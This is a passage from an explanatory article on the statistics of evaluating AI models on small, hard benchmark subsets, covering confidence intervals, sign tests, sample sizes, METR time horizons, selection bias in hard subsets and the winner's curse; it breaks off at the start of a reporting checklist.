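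Wang measured both kinds of noise for a very large number of model pairs and found that, after pairing, run noise was usually larger than question noise. On MATH-500, the question part of the standard error was typically less than half of the run part. In a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. In these cases averaging several runs makes a paired comparison much more sensitive. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them:

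| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference with p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

The balance between run noise and question noise also depends on temperature. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, run noise made up most of the total at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise made up most of it at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

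For a quick estimate with one run per question, Wang suggests treating the variance of the paired difference as s(1 − s)/n, where s is the models' average score and n is the number of questions. This is half the variance of an unpaired comparison. The rule follows from assuming that the models share one success rate on each question and that these rates have a Beta(s, 1 − s) distribution, which is U-shaped, with many values near 0 and 1. It fits most of his data, but not multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing.

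The same assumption predicts how much a single agent's score varies between runs, and we can check it against the SWE-bench experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4 percent of 500 issues. The assumption predicts a standard deviation of 1.5 points for that agent, which matches what they measured. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent it also predicts 1.5 points, but they measured 1.1. The rule is accurate enough for planning but not for a final analysis.

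The drawback of averaging is that, with enough runs, even a small consistent difference becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering true-or-false questions, one with a 60 percent chance of being right on each question and the other with a 61 percent chance. Enough runs would show that the second model is better. Yet if each model answered every question many times and gave its most frequent answer, both would score 100 percent.

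### Whether harder problems can make up for small samples

Agent benchmarks are often small. Many people accept this because the problems are too hard to solve by guessing, so each success seems to be stronger evidence than a correct answer on a multiple-choice test. For example, nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved a famous open problem.

Wang agrees about the open problem but not about the benchmarks. A success that everyone thought nearly impossible is very informative, but for the same reason it almost never happens, and we learn almost nothing from the expected failure. If successes are common enough for a benchmark to rank models, they are no longer so surprising, and the usual statistics apply.

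If a model solves a problem with probability p, one run gives an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50 percent, but only 0.08 bits at 1 percent. One run on each of 48 problems with a 1 percent success rate therefore gives about 3.9 bits, less than one run on each of four problems that the model solves half the time. A pass at a 1 percent success rate is rare but gives 6.6 bits by itself, which explains why it attracts so much attention.

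Wang points out that interviewers learn a lot about a job candidate from a few hard problems because they watch how the candidate works. A pass/fail grade discards that information. He concludes that smaller and harder benchmarks will need to extract more information from each question. One way to do this is to count completed steps, as AISI does on a cyber range.

### Intervals for a small set of instances

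Suppose an evaluator draws instances at random and runs a method once on each. Every run then has the same probability of passing, which is the average success rate for problems of that kind. The intervals used earlier for reruns therefore apply here, with n as the number of instances, and they include both question noise and run noise.

Suppose a method solves 1 of 20 problems. The textbook formula gives a confidence interval of 5 percent plus or minus 9.6 points, or about −5 to 15 percent. A negative solve rate is impossible, but the more serious error is that the upper end is too low. The Wilson interval is 1 to 24 percent, so the data are compatible with a method that solves nearly a quarter of such problems.

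Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates and simulated 200 benchmarks of each size for each rate. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior contained the true rate about as often as they should, even with three questions. The textbook interval contained it too rarely, especially on the smallest benchmarks. The *bootstrap* also contained it too rarely. This method draws new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average changes. Because it only reuses observed results, if all 20 are failures, every new sample will be 20 failures too.

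Those simulations treated the questions as unrelated, but many benchmarks contain several questions about one text, or several bugs from one piece of software. A method that works well on that software will tend to fix several of its bugs. In a second simulation, Bowyer and colleagues gave each group of questions its own success rate. Intervals that ignored the groups were too narrow. The textbook interval with the standard correction for groups was also too narrow when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups kept the right coverage at every sample size. The typical correlation between questions in the same group was high, at about 0.5, so the effect may be milder in practice.

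A simple formula gives an idea of the cost. If n instances come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation r, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

unrelated instances. Twenty bugs from four software projects, five from each, with r = 0.3, count as about nine.

For paired comparisons of two methods, there is now a better interval than the Bayesian one that Bowyer and colleagues proposed. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that an interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms. Suppose that in n instances the new method alone passes W and the rival alone passes L. The recipe adds one to each count and two to n, which gives w = (W + 1)/(n + 2) and l = (L + 1)/(n + 2). The 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates is

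w − l ± 1.96 × √((w + l − (w − l)²) / (n + 2))

If a new method solves one of 20 instances that its rival misses, and their results otherwise match, the interval for the difference in their solve rates is −11 to 20 points, so the new method could be substantially better than the rival or somewhat worse. Arawjo also advises against using the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

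All these intervals assume that nobody chose the instances with the results in mind.

### How many instances are enough

The number depends on what the evaluator wants to show.

For a claim that one method is better than another, the simplest test is the *sign test*. It uses only the discordant instances, those that one method passes and the other fails. If the methods were equally good, each discordant instance would favor either of them with probability one half. With W wins and L losses for the new method, where W is larger, the two-sided p-value is

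2 × [C(W + L, 0) + C(W + L, 1) + … + C(W + L, L)] / 2^(W + L)

Five wins and no losses give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six wins and no losses give 0.031. A new method therefore needs at least six discordant instances, all in its favor, and each loss raises the number of wins it needs.

| Instances only the rival solved | Instances only the new method must solve | p-value |
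|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.041 |

A single-instance outlier is one win and no losses, which gives a p-value of 1. The test counts only discordant instances, those that one method passes and the other fails, so a benchmark may have to be large to supply the six needed for a significant result. Suppose the new method solves 30 percent of the problems and the rival solves 10 percent, all of which the new method also solves. Then a fifth of the instances are discordant. With 20 instances, the chance of getting at least six discordant ones is 20 percent, so the test will usually miss a threefold difference in success rates.

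To plan a comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₂, on separate sets of instances with one run each, we can use

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

instances for each method. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² and gives an 80 percent chance of a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Telling 10 percent from 30 percent takes 7.85 × 0.30/0.04, or about 60 instances per method. Telling 5 percent from 10 percent takes 7.85 × 0.1375/0.0025, or more than 400. The second comparison needs about seven times as many because the difference is only a quarter as large, and its square is in the denominator.

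In a paired comparison, the expression in square brackets becomes d − (p₁ − p₂)², where d is the share of discordant instances. Pairing reduces the number of instances needed more when the two methods' results agree more strongly, and doesn't reduce it if the results are independent. The reduction is largest when the better method passes every instance that the other passes. The "typical" column below uses Wang's rule.

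| Success rates to tell apart | Unpaired, instances per method | Paired, typical | Paired, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 | 32 | 32 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 218 | 150 |
| 30% and 50% | 91 | 48 | 32 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | 783 | 150 |

These approximations slightly underestimate the number of instances needed when few are discordant. In the best case for 10 and 30 percent, for example, the exact sign test needs 39 instances instead of 32. A hard subset of 20 can reveal only very large differences. FrontierMath Tier 4, with 48 problems, could distinguish 10 percent from 30 percent in a paired comparison, but not 5 percent from 10 percent.

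### How many runs of a whole benchmark

An evaluator with a fixed benchmark can run it more times but can't add problems. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs of SWE-bench Verified each of two agents needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement. They used the lowest, middle and highest standard deviations between runs in their data. Each cell gives the number of runs needed for a p-value below 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001.

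| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 / 12 / 17 | 36 / 53 / 77 | 51 / 76 / 111 |
| 2 points | 2 / 3 / 5 | 9 / 14 / 20 | 13 / 19 / 28 |
| 5 points | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 5 |
| 10 points | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 2 |

Detecting a one-point improvement at the middle level of noise takes 36 runs of 500 issues for each agent, or 36,000 trajectories in all. On a subset of 20 issues with the same mix of difficulty, the standard deviation would be five times as large, about 7.5 points, so detecting the same improvement would take 25 times as many runs.

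The table accounts only for run noise, so it shows how many runs are needed to establish that one agent is better on these 500 issues. A claim about fixing software bugs in general must also account for question noise, which comes from the choice of issues. Suppose the gap between two agents' success rates varies from issue to issue with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average gap over 500 issues then has a standard error of 1.1 points from question noise alone. A true one-point advantage would be smaller than that error, however many runs the evaluator made.

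### Sharing information across instances

Ten runs on one instance give a very uncertain estimate of its success rate. A *hierarchical model* improves such estimates by analysing all instances and methods together. A common version is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each method an ability and each instance a difficulty, and the probability of a pass depends on the difference:

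p = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If most methods fail an instance, the model estimates that it is difficult and gives one unexpected pass on it limited weight. But the model assumes that a single ability scale describes every method. An agent that is weak in general may be good at one type of problem, and a single-instance outlier may be such a case. The *beta-binomial* extension allows for this by letting each method's true success rate on each instance vary around the value that the Rasch formula predicts.

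All of a method's runs on an instance share the same departure from the prediction, so they provide less information about general ability than the same number of independent results. If the scatter corresponds to a correlation of 0.1 between runs, eight runs are as informative about ability as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.1), or about 4.7, independent ones.

Two studies found that the extension matters. In 2026, Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, applied it to the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and to Toolathlon, a benchmark of office, research and technical tasks. On both, the extension fitted the repeated runs much better than the plain Rasch model did. The agents' ranking hardly changed (the correlation was at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. A leaderboard can therefore rank models sensibly but overstate the certainty that one beats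 the next.

*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, reached the same conclusion about repeated runs. The beta-binomial version predicted left-out results better than the plain version by 155 units of log probability, with a standard error of 21. A further refinement, which let some flaws separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than other flaws did, made no clear difference.

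When a method solves only one instance, a hierarchical model pulls the estimated success rate on that instance toward the method's results on the others. Suppose a method passes 1 of 20 hard instances, with one run on each. If success rates on such instances follow a Beta(0.2, 3.8) distribution, with a mean of 5 percent, the estimate for the solved instance is (0.2 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 24 percent. This calculation can include the discovery run because the 19 failures are also in the data.

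However, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Beta(0.05, 0.95) also has an average of 5 percent but puts more of the success rates near 0 and 1, and it gives an estimate of 53 percent. Data from one run per instance fit both distributions equally well. A hierarchical model therefore reduces the amount of data needed, but the evaluator still needs repeated runs on several instances to choose between the distributions.

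### METR's long tasks

METR's work shows what happens when a benchmark has too few instances of the kind that matters most. METR summarizes a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of all lengths:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Results on short tasks therefore affect the estimate for long ones.

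METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how METR expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The expansion raised the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 slightly, from 4.8 to 5.3 hours, and narrowed the 95 percent interval from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours.

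The improvement did not last, because the next model was better. In February, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours. The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper end was extrapolated far beyond the data. Each model typically attempts every task eight times, but more attempts would hardly have narrowed the interval. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. It calculates its intervals by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts, so the intervals include question noise and allow for related tasks.

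METR's later checks on Opus 4.6 show how much a few tasks can matter. After METR corrected an error in the curve fitting, the model's horizon was about 12 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, the horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Five machine-learning research tasks accounted for nearly all of the drop. Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Training on the public tasks could have caused this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not used them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other, similar tasks, so METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

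The shape of the curve also affects the estimated horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the change could only improve its results. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the curve's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In his analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so short tasks are an uncertain guide to long ones.

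The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for this uncertainty widens the intervals for individual models by 14 percent, but changes the estimated doubling time of the horizon by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A trend across many models and a wide range of task lengths can be fairly secure even when the figure for each model is uncertain.

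By the end of that winter, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Measuring a horizon at 99 percent reliability would require far more tasks. METR estimates about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, more than the whole suite of 228. This agrees with the earlier calculation that ruling out a success rate of 99 percent or less takes 299 passes in a row. Here the passes have to come from different tasks, because 300 runs of one task would never reveal the unusual task on which the model fails. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1 percent. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

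METR published results on new, harder tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The longer tasks should give METR evidence at task lengths where it previously had to extrapolate.

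The new evaluation also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. More software tasks with checkable answers would narrow the intervals around the models' time horizons, but they would not show how well the models handle tasks that call for judgment.

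## Choosing a hard subset without building in the result

Instances that every method passes can't show which method is better, so researchers often compare methods on a hard subset of a benchmark. The usual statistical tests are valid on such a subset only if nobody used the results under comparison to pick the instances. Researchers can easily break this condition by accident, for example by defining "hard" as "the baseline failed it", where the baseline is the existing method the new one is meant to beat.

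### Regression to the mean

Suppose a baseline has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 instances. It runs once on each and fails about 50. A researcher calls those 50 the hard subset and runs the baseline on them again under a new name. This time it passes about 25. The researcher then reports 0 percent for the baseline and 50 percent for the "new" method. With 25 wins and no losses, the sign test gives a p-value of 6 in 100 million.

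This is *regression to the mean*. An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, which doesn't carry over, so the next measurement tends to be closer to the average. This is one reason Cacioli found that questions with low scores mostly improved in the next model version. The copy would also fail about 25 of the 50 instances that the baseline passed, but the subset excludes those 50 and so hides the failures.

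When the success rate p varies between instances, the expected score of an identical method on the baseline's failures is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

The numerator is the run noise, and the denominator is the baseline's average failure rate. The score is zero only if the baseline's result on each instance never changes between runs.

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 repeatedly on FrontierMath. The first run solved about 85 of the 290 problems, and the second solved about 16 of the 205 that the first had failed, so an unchanged model appeared to gain 8 percent on that subset. ChatGPT Agent solved 80 problems in one run and 99 across two, an apparent gain of 9 percent (19 of 210). The effect is much smaller than in the example because GPT-5 nearly always fails most of these problems.

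Requiring the baseline to fail several times helps, but only slowly if the new method gets as many runs as the baseline had:

| Failed GPT-5 runs required | Problems left | Solved at least once by the same number of further GPT-5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 16 (7.8%) |
| 2 | 189 | 13 (6.9%) |
| 4 | 176 | 9 (5.1%) |
| 8 | 167 | 7 (4.2%) |
| 16 | 160 | 4 (2.5%) |

A model may be able to solve a problem even after failing it 128 times. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B twice on competition mathematics, with 128 samples per problem each time and no training in between. In the first test, 25 problems received no correct answer. In the second, the model solved seven of them, each with a single correct sample. Across 110 such comparisons, an average of 17.6 percent of the problems unsolved in the first test were solved in the second. Requiring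 two correct samples to count a problem as solved reduced the average to 5.8 percent.

They pooled 11 separate tests of the untrained model, giving 1,408 samples per problem, and compared the new model with this pool using Fisher's exact test on each problem, with a correction for the number of problems. They then held back each of the 11 tests in turn and treated it as a new model, and the procedure found no gains in any of them. It did detect improvement on 36 of the 60 problems after Qwen3-8B was trained on a stronger model's solutions.

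### Ways to define "hard"

| Definition | Main cost | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human time or expert rating | Experts must work through or rate the instances | The instances may not be hard for models |
| Failures of models outside the comparison | Runs of several other models | Relatives of those models may score too low, and faulty instances accumulate |
| One set of runs to select, fresh runs to score | Extra runs of every method | If only the baseline's runs select, its real weaknesses are overrepresented |
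| A rule chosen on some instances and tested on the rest | Fewer instances for the test | Larger random error, and any faults that both parts share |

The time people take to solve a problem and expert ratings are the safest basis for choosing hard problems, because neither depends on any model's results. But different problems are hard for people and for models. Kelly and colleagues tested both on simple questions, and in their data the correlation between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The questions were written to make models fail, so the correlation may be different for ordinary hard problems.

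A formula can choose the hard subset instead of experts. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses a score to select 134 hard items based only on properties of the problems, such as how badly a tempting shortcut fails. The researchers fixed the subset before running any model on it. However, earlier model results had influenced which five families of problems they studied, so they limit their conclusions to those families.

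Failures of outside models are easier to collect, and the problems those models fail are often hard for other models too. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on describing time series, has a hard subset made of questions that Qwen 2.5 Omni got wrong. Five other models scored 5 to 29 percentage points lower on it than on questions Qwen got right. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, was less successful at selecting a hard subset. One of its four criteria was that GPT-4o-mini had failed the original question in all eight attempts. Nine leading models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on the subset, and one scored no lower.

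Using several outside models to choose the hard subset makes it depend less on the quirks of any one model. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) rates a question's difficulty for each of four models by how many of the other three answered it correctly, so a model's own lucky or unlucky answer doesn't affect the rating. A comparison of two methods needs the same subset for both, so the researcher has to choose it without using either method's results.

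Leaving the scored models out of the selection panel matters because, if the same answers are used for selecting and scoring, being on the panel can lower a model's score but never raise it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) studies benchmarks that keep only the questions few models on a panel can solve. A model's own result affects the selection only when the number of other panel models that solved a question already equals the maximum allowed. The question then stays if the model fails it and is dropped if the model passes. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, the loss was 4.07 points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 points with 96. Selecting only the questions a baseline fails is the extreme case, because the baseline is the only model on the panel.

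Models related to those on the panel can also score slightly lower. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, non-voting models from that line scored 0.66 points lower than comparable models from other lines. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, includes a similar check in which each developer's models play no part in the selection. For OpenAI's and Google's models, the effect was smaller than the noise in a single model's score.

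Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, tested whether their method of selecting questions biased the scores. They started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models had answered incorrectly. They then repeated the selection, leaving out one model at a time, and scored the omitted model. They concluded that the bias was close to zero for mid-ranked models.

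Their figures show a larger effect on a weaker model. Without Llama 3.3 70B's vote, 1,505 questions qualify, and Llama gets 52.9 percent of them right. Including its vote adds 191 questions, all of which it got wrong, and lowers its score to 46.9 percent. Mistral Large's vote adds only 17 questions and lowers its score from 75.4 to 74.6 percent. Including the two models' own votes widens the gap between them by about five percentage points.

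A hard subset can also go out of date quickly. Within six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored higher than any of the seven original models, and the best had reached 91.6 percent.

The strictest definition, which includes only the instances that every model failed, has a different weakness in that it concentrates faulty instances. Suppose 20 of 1,000 instances have wrong answer keys, so that no correct answer can pass, and all models fail the same 49 of the other 980. The subset then has 20 faulty instances out of 69, which raises their share from 2 percent in the full benchmark to 29 percent.

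In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, all twelve models missed 107 questions. One of the study's examples depends on a figure missing from the dataset, and in another a typing error has corrupted the correct option. In both, the models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. No clinician had checked the 107 questions, so the study describes them as needing review, not as confirmed errors.

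### Separating selection from scoring

A researcher who wants to use the baseline's failures can remove the effect of luck by running the baseline on them again. In the opening example, the baseline would pass about 25 of its 50 failures on a second run, the same as the copy. The extra run covers half of the instances.

Choosing instances where the baseline is really weak gives the new method an advantage that fresh runs don't remove. Suppose two methods each solve 50 of 100 instances on every run, and 25 of those instances are the same. On the 50 that the baseline fails, the new method always scores 50 percent and the baseline always scores zero. The difference on those instances is real, but it doesn't make the new method better overall, because the baseline would win by the same margin on the 50 that the new method fails.

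The researcher could solve this problem with a rule that treats both methods alike, such as taking every instance that at least one of them failed. In this example there are 75 such instances, and each method solves 25 of them. If results vary between runs, the researcher still needs fresh runs for scoring.

Li's data suggest how much of the bias would remain with fresh runs. When the subset was chosen by a vote based on eight models' answers to one version of the BigCodeBench prompts, those models lost 4.05 points on the same answers and 1.24 points on their answers to another version. About a third of the loss remained, presumably because a model tends to have trouble with the same tasks in both versions. This is only a rough guide, because changing the prompt is not quite the same as rerunning the model.

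Splitting the instances also works if "hard" is defined by a rule that applies to new instances, such as "bugs whose fix changes more than three files". The researcher can look at all the results on one half to find a good rule, then test the methods on the instances in the other half that fit it. With half the instances, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large. The researcher has to make the split before anyone looks at the results for the second half.

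A single split can be lucky or unlucky. To address this when measuring the performance of tuned prompts, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeatedly split a pool of questions that weren't used in the tuning. In each split, one part sets each candidate prompt's weight and the other measures the result, and they average the results over the splits. Because the splits share questions, they aren't independent tests, so the confidence interval has to come from resampling the questions.

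### Trying many subsets and reporting one

Statisticians call it *double dipping* when someone uses the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces the concern to a warning by Koopmans in 1949 and quotes Breiman, who in 1992 called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

Double dipping on benchmarks can look reasonable. A researcher might define the hard subset as problems that take a person more than four hours, then try a two-hour cutoff, then try problems that fewer than a fifth of earlier models solved. Each definition makes sense by itself, but if the researcher tries several and reports the one on which the new method does best, the result is biased, even if that definition uses only human times.

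Suppose a researcher compares a new method with a baseline that is in fact identical, each with a success rate of 50 percent, by running both once on ten separate subsets of 20 instances. The difference between their scores on a subset has a standard deviation of 16 points. The new method's largest lead across the ten subsets averages 24 points, so the researcher can expect to find a subset on which the new method scores, for example, 65 percent and the baseline 40.

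The simplest precaution is to define the hard subset before running the methods. If it's too late for that, the researcher can divide the significance threshold by the number of subsets tried, which should include any looked at briefly and dropped. With ten subsets, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and the sign test then needs nine wins and no losses instead of six. This correction is stricter than necessary if the subsets overlap.

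If nobody kept count, the researcher can rerun all the methods on the chosen subset. This removes the effect of luck in the original runs, but the researcher may still have picked instances that happen to suit the new method. The new results therefore support a claim only about those instances, and a broader claim requires testing on new instances.

### Benchmarks built from models' mistakes

Sometimes the selection happens before the benchmark is published. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, filtered 437 of its questions against GPT-3 and left another 380 unfiltered. It reported results for the two groups separately, so readers could see how much the filtering mattered. Humanity's Last Exam excluded any question that an AI answered correctly during testing, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. That filtering partly explains why models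 of the time scored low.

Humanity's First Exam takes the same approach to easy questions. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that most people can answer and that a leading model would look foolish getting wrong. They built the set in several stages:

1. They wrote new questions and tried each one four times on five models. A question stayed only if at least one of these 20 answers was wrong. This left 321 questions that also met their standards for simplicity and surprise.
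2. They wrote four variants of each question, for example by changing names or the layout of a picture. A variant stayed only if at least one of seven models got it wrong in four tries. They completed 315 families of five questions.
3. Four people tried each original question. Families stayed if at least three of the four answered correctly, which left 251.
4. A review for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys removed another 115 families. Dropping one variant from each of the remaining 136 gave the final 544 questions.

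The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure counts a family of four questions as passed only if the model answers every question correctly in all four runs, 16 answers in total. The same five models passed 86 percent of families on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92 percent.

Some drop is inevitable when 16 answers all have to be right. If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being correct, a model would pass 61 percent of the families. The actual figure is higher because the errors are concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it got wrong in only some runs.

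The first filter excluded every question that the five models always answered correctly, and we cannot tell from the final set how common such questions are. The 86 percent therefore does not mean that leading models are unreliable on 14 percent of simple tasks. If all five models had a 1 percent error rate on a question, it had an 18 percent chance of passing the filter, and at a 5 percent error rate the chance was 64 percent. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they measured reliability on tasks selected to expose weaknesses rather than on a random sample of everyday questions.

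Comparisons between the 18 models are less affected because none of them was among the seven used to select questions, although their results played a part in the final review. The seven included three models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, which might have helped OpenAI's newer models slightly. If the effect is similar to the 0.66 points that Li measured under a different rule, it would explain little of GPT-6.2 Astra's 6.6-point single-try lead over Claude Opus 5.5.

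### The winner's curse

Picking the top method from a ranking has the same effect as picking the most extreme instances. The method with the highest score is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky, so its score tends to be too high. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the value most.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates testing two models on 500 tasks, with true success rates of 50.0 and 50.5 percent. The higher-scoring model scores 51.5 percent on average, but its true rate averages only 50.3 percent. The worse model wins 43 percent of the time.

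They estimate the inflation on real leaderboards by resampling the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed. For each task drawn, keep the results of all 173 entries together, since a hard task tends to be hard for all of them.
2. Rank the entries on these tasks. Take the winner's score on the draw and subtract the same entry's score on all 500 tasks.
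3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores vary less on 500 tasks than on 268.
5. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

The draws are smaller than the benchmark because, even when two entries are equally good, one will usually be slightly ahead on the 500 tasks by luck. Full-sized draws would partly preserve that lead, while smaller draws are noisier and let either entry win.

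Two entries tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2 percent. The 0.9-point correction lowers both scores to 78.3 percent. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction. The ranking is also uncertain, and the analysis puts 13 entries in the leading group.

To check the correction, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues randomly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, 200 times each, then picked the top entry on one half and scored it on the other. Before correction, the winning score was off by an average of 2.38 points. The correction reduced this to 0.73 points. Both figures are for half-sized benchmarks, where the inflation is about 1.4 times as large as on the full ones. The correction can be too large when one model is clearly better than the rest.

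The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it matters more on a small, hard subset. If the entries were as close on 20 tasks as on the full 500, an inflation of 0.9 points would grow to about 4.5 points. Two of the real benchmarks have only 50 tasks, and their corrections are 3.1 and 3.9 points.

Picking the most striking instance from a set of results inflates its success rate for the same reason, but the inflation can be much larger. Suppose a method has a 10 percent chance of solving each of 20 instances on any run, and runs ten times on each. The instance with the most passes will have about three on average, so its success rate will look like 30 percent. With one run per instance, any instance that passes has an observed rate of 100 percent, 90 points too high.

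The resampling correction can't fix this because it works by drawing different tasks, and a claim about one instance involves only one task. Resampling runs doesn't help either if there is only one run, because every draw repeats the same success. The split-half check still works if it splits runs instead of tasks. The discovery run is used to pick the instance, and fresh reruns are used to measure performance on it.

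## Reporting the result

Readers can check a claim about a hard problem only if they know how many runs each method made and how many passed. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too often base pass@1 on a single run and too rarely state the number of runs. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so practice in product announcements may be better or worse. Two reviewers reading the same paper disagreed fairly often (their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but correcting errors of that size is unlikely to turn 16 percent into a majority.

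Repeated runs can greatly change which hard tasks a model appears to solve. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has 107 tasks in operations research, the mathematics of planning things like delivery routes and staff schedules. Li and colleagues graded the tasks by difficulty while building them, with 32 easy, 41 medium and 34 hard, and ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each. It solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one of them every time. Its average pass rate of 13.7 percent corresponds to 14 passes in 102 runs, so nine of the 11 tasks had one pass in three. A list of the hard tasks it "can solve", based on a single run, would have contained mostly different tasks each time. Li and colleagues describe the variation in average scores as modest, which is compatible with this result because much of the luck cancels in an average over 34 tasks.

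Partial scores on a single task can swing just as widely. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work in real business software, which they use through a web browser, and scores them by the weighted share of checkpoints they pass. In three runs of a task about an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. Qwen was far ahead in the first run and far behind in the third. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68, although the software started in the same state every time. The agents did not complete the task in any of these runs. Shi and colleagues chose these examples because they are striking. Across the whole benchmark, taking the best of three attempts raised the average score of four models by about 8 points, so the typical swing is smaller.

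### What to include

A report on a small hard subset needs seven things.

1. The selection rule. Say who chose the subset, when, by what rule, and whether they had seen any of the results. List any other definitions they tried.
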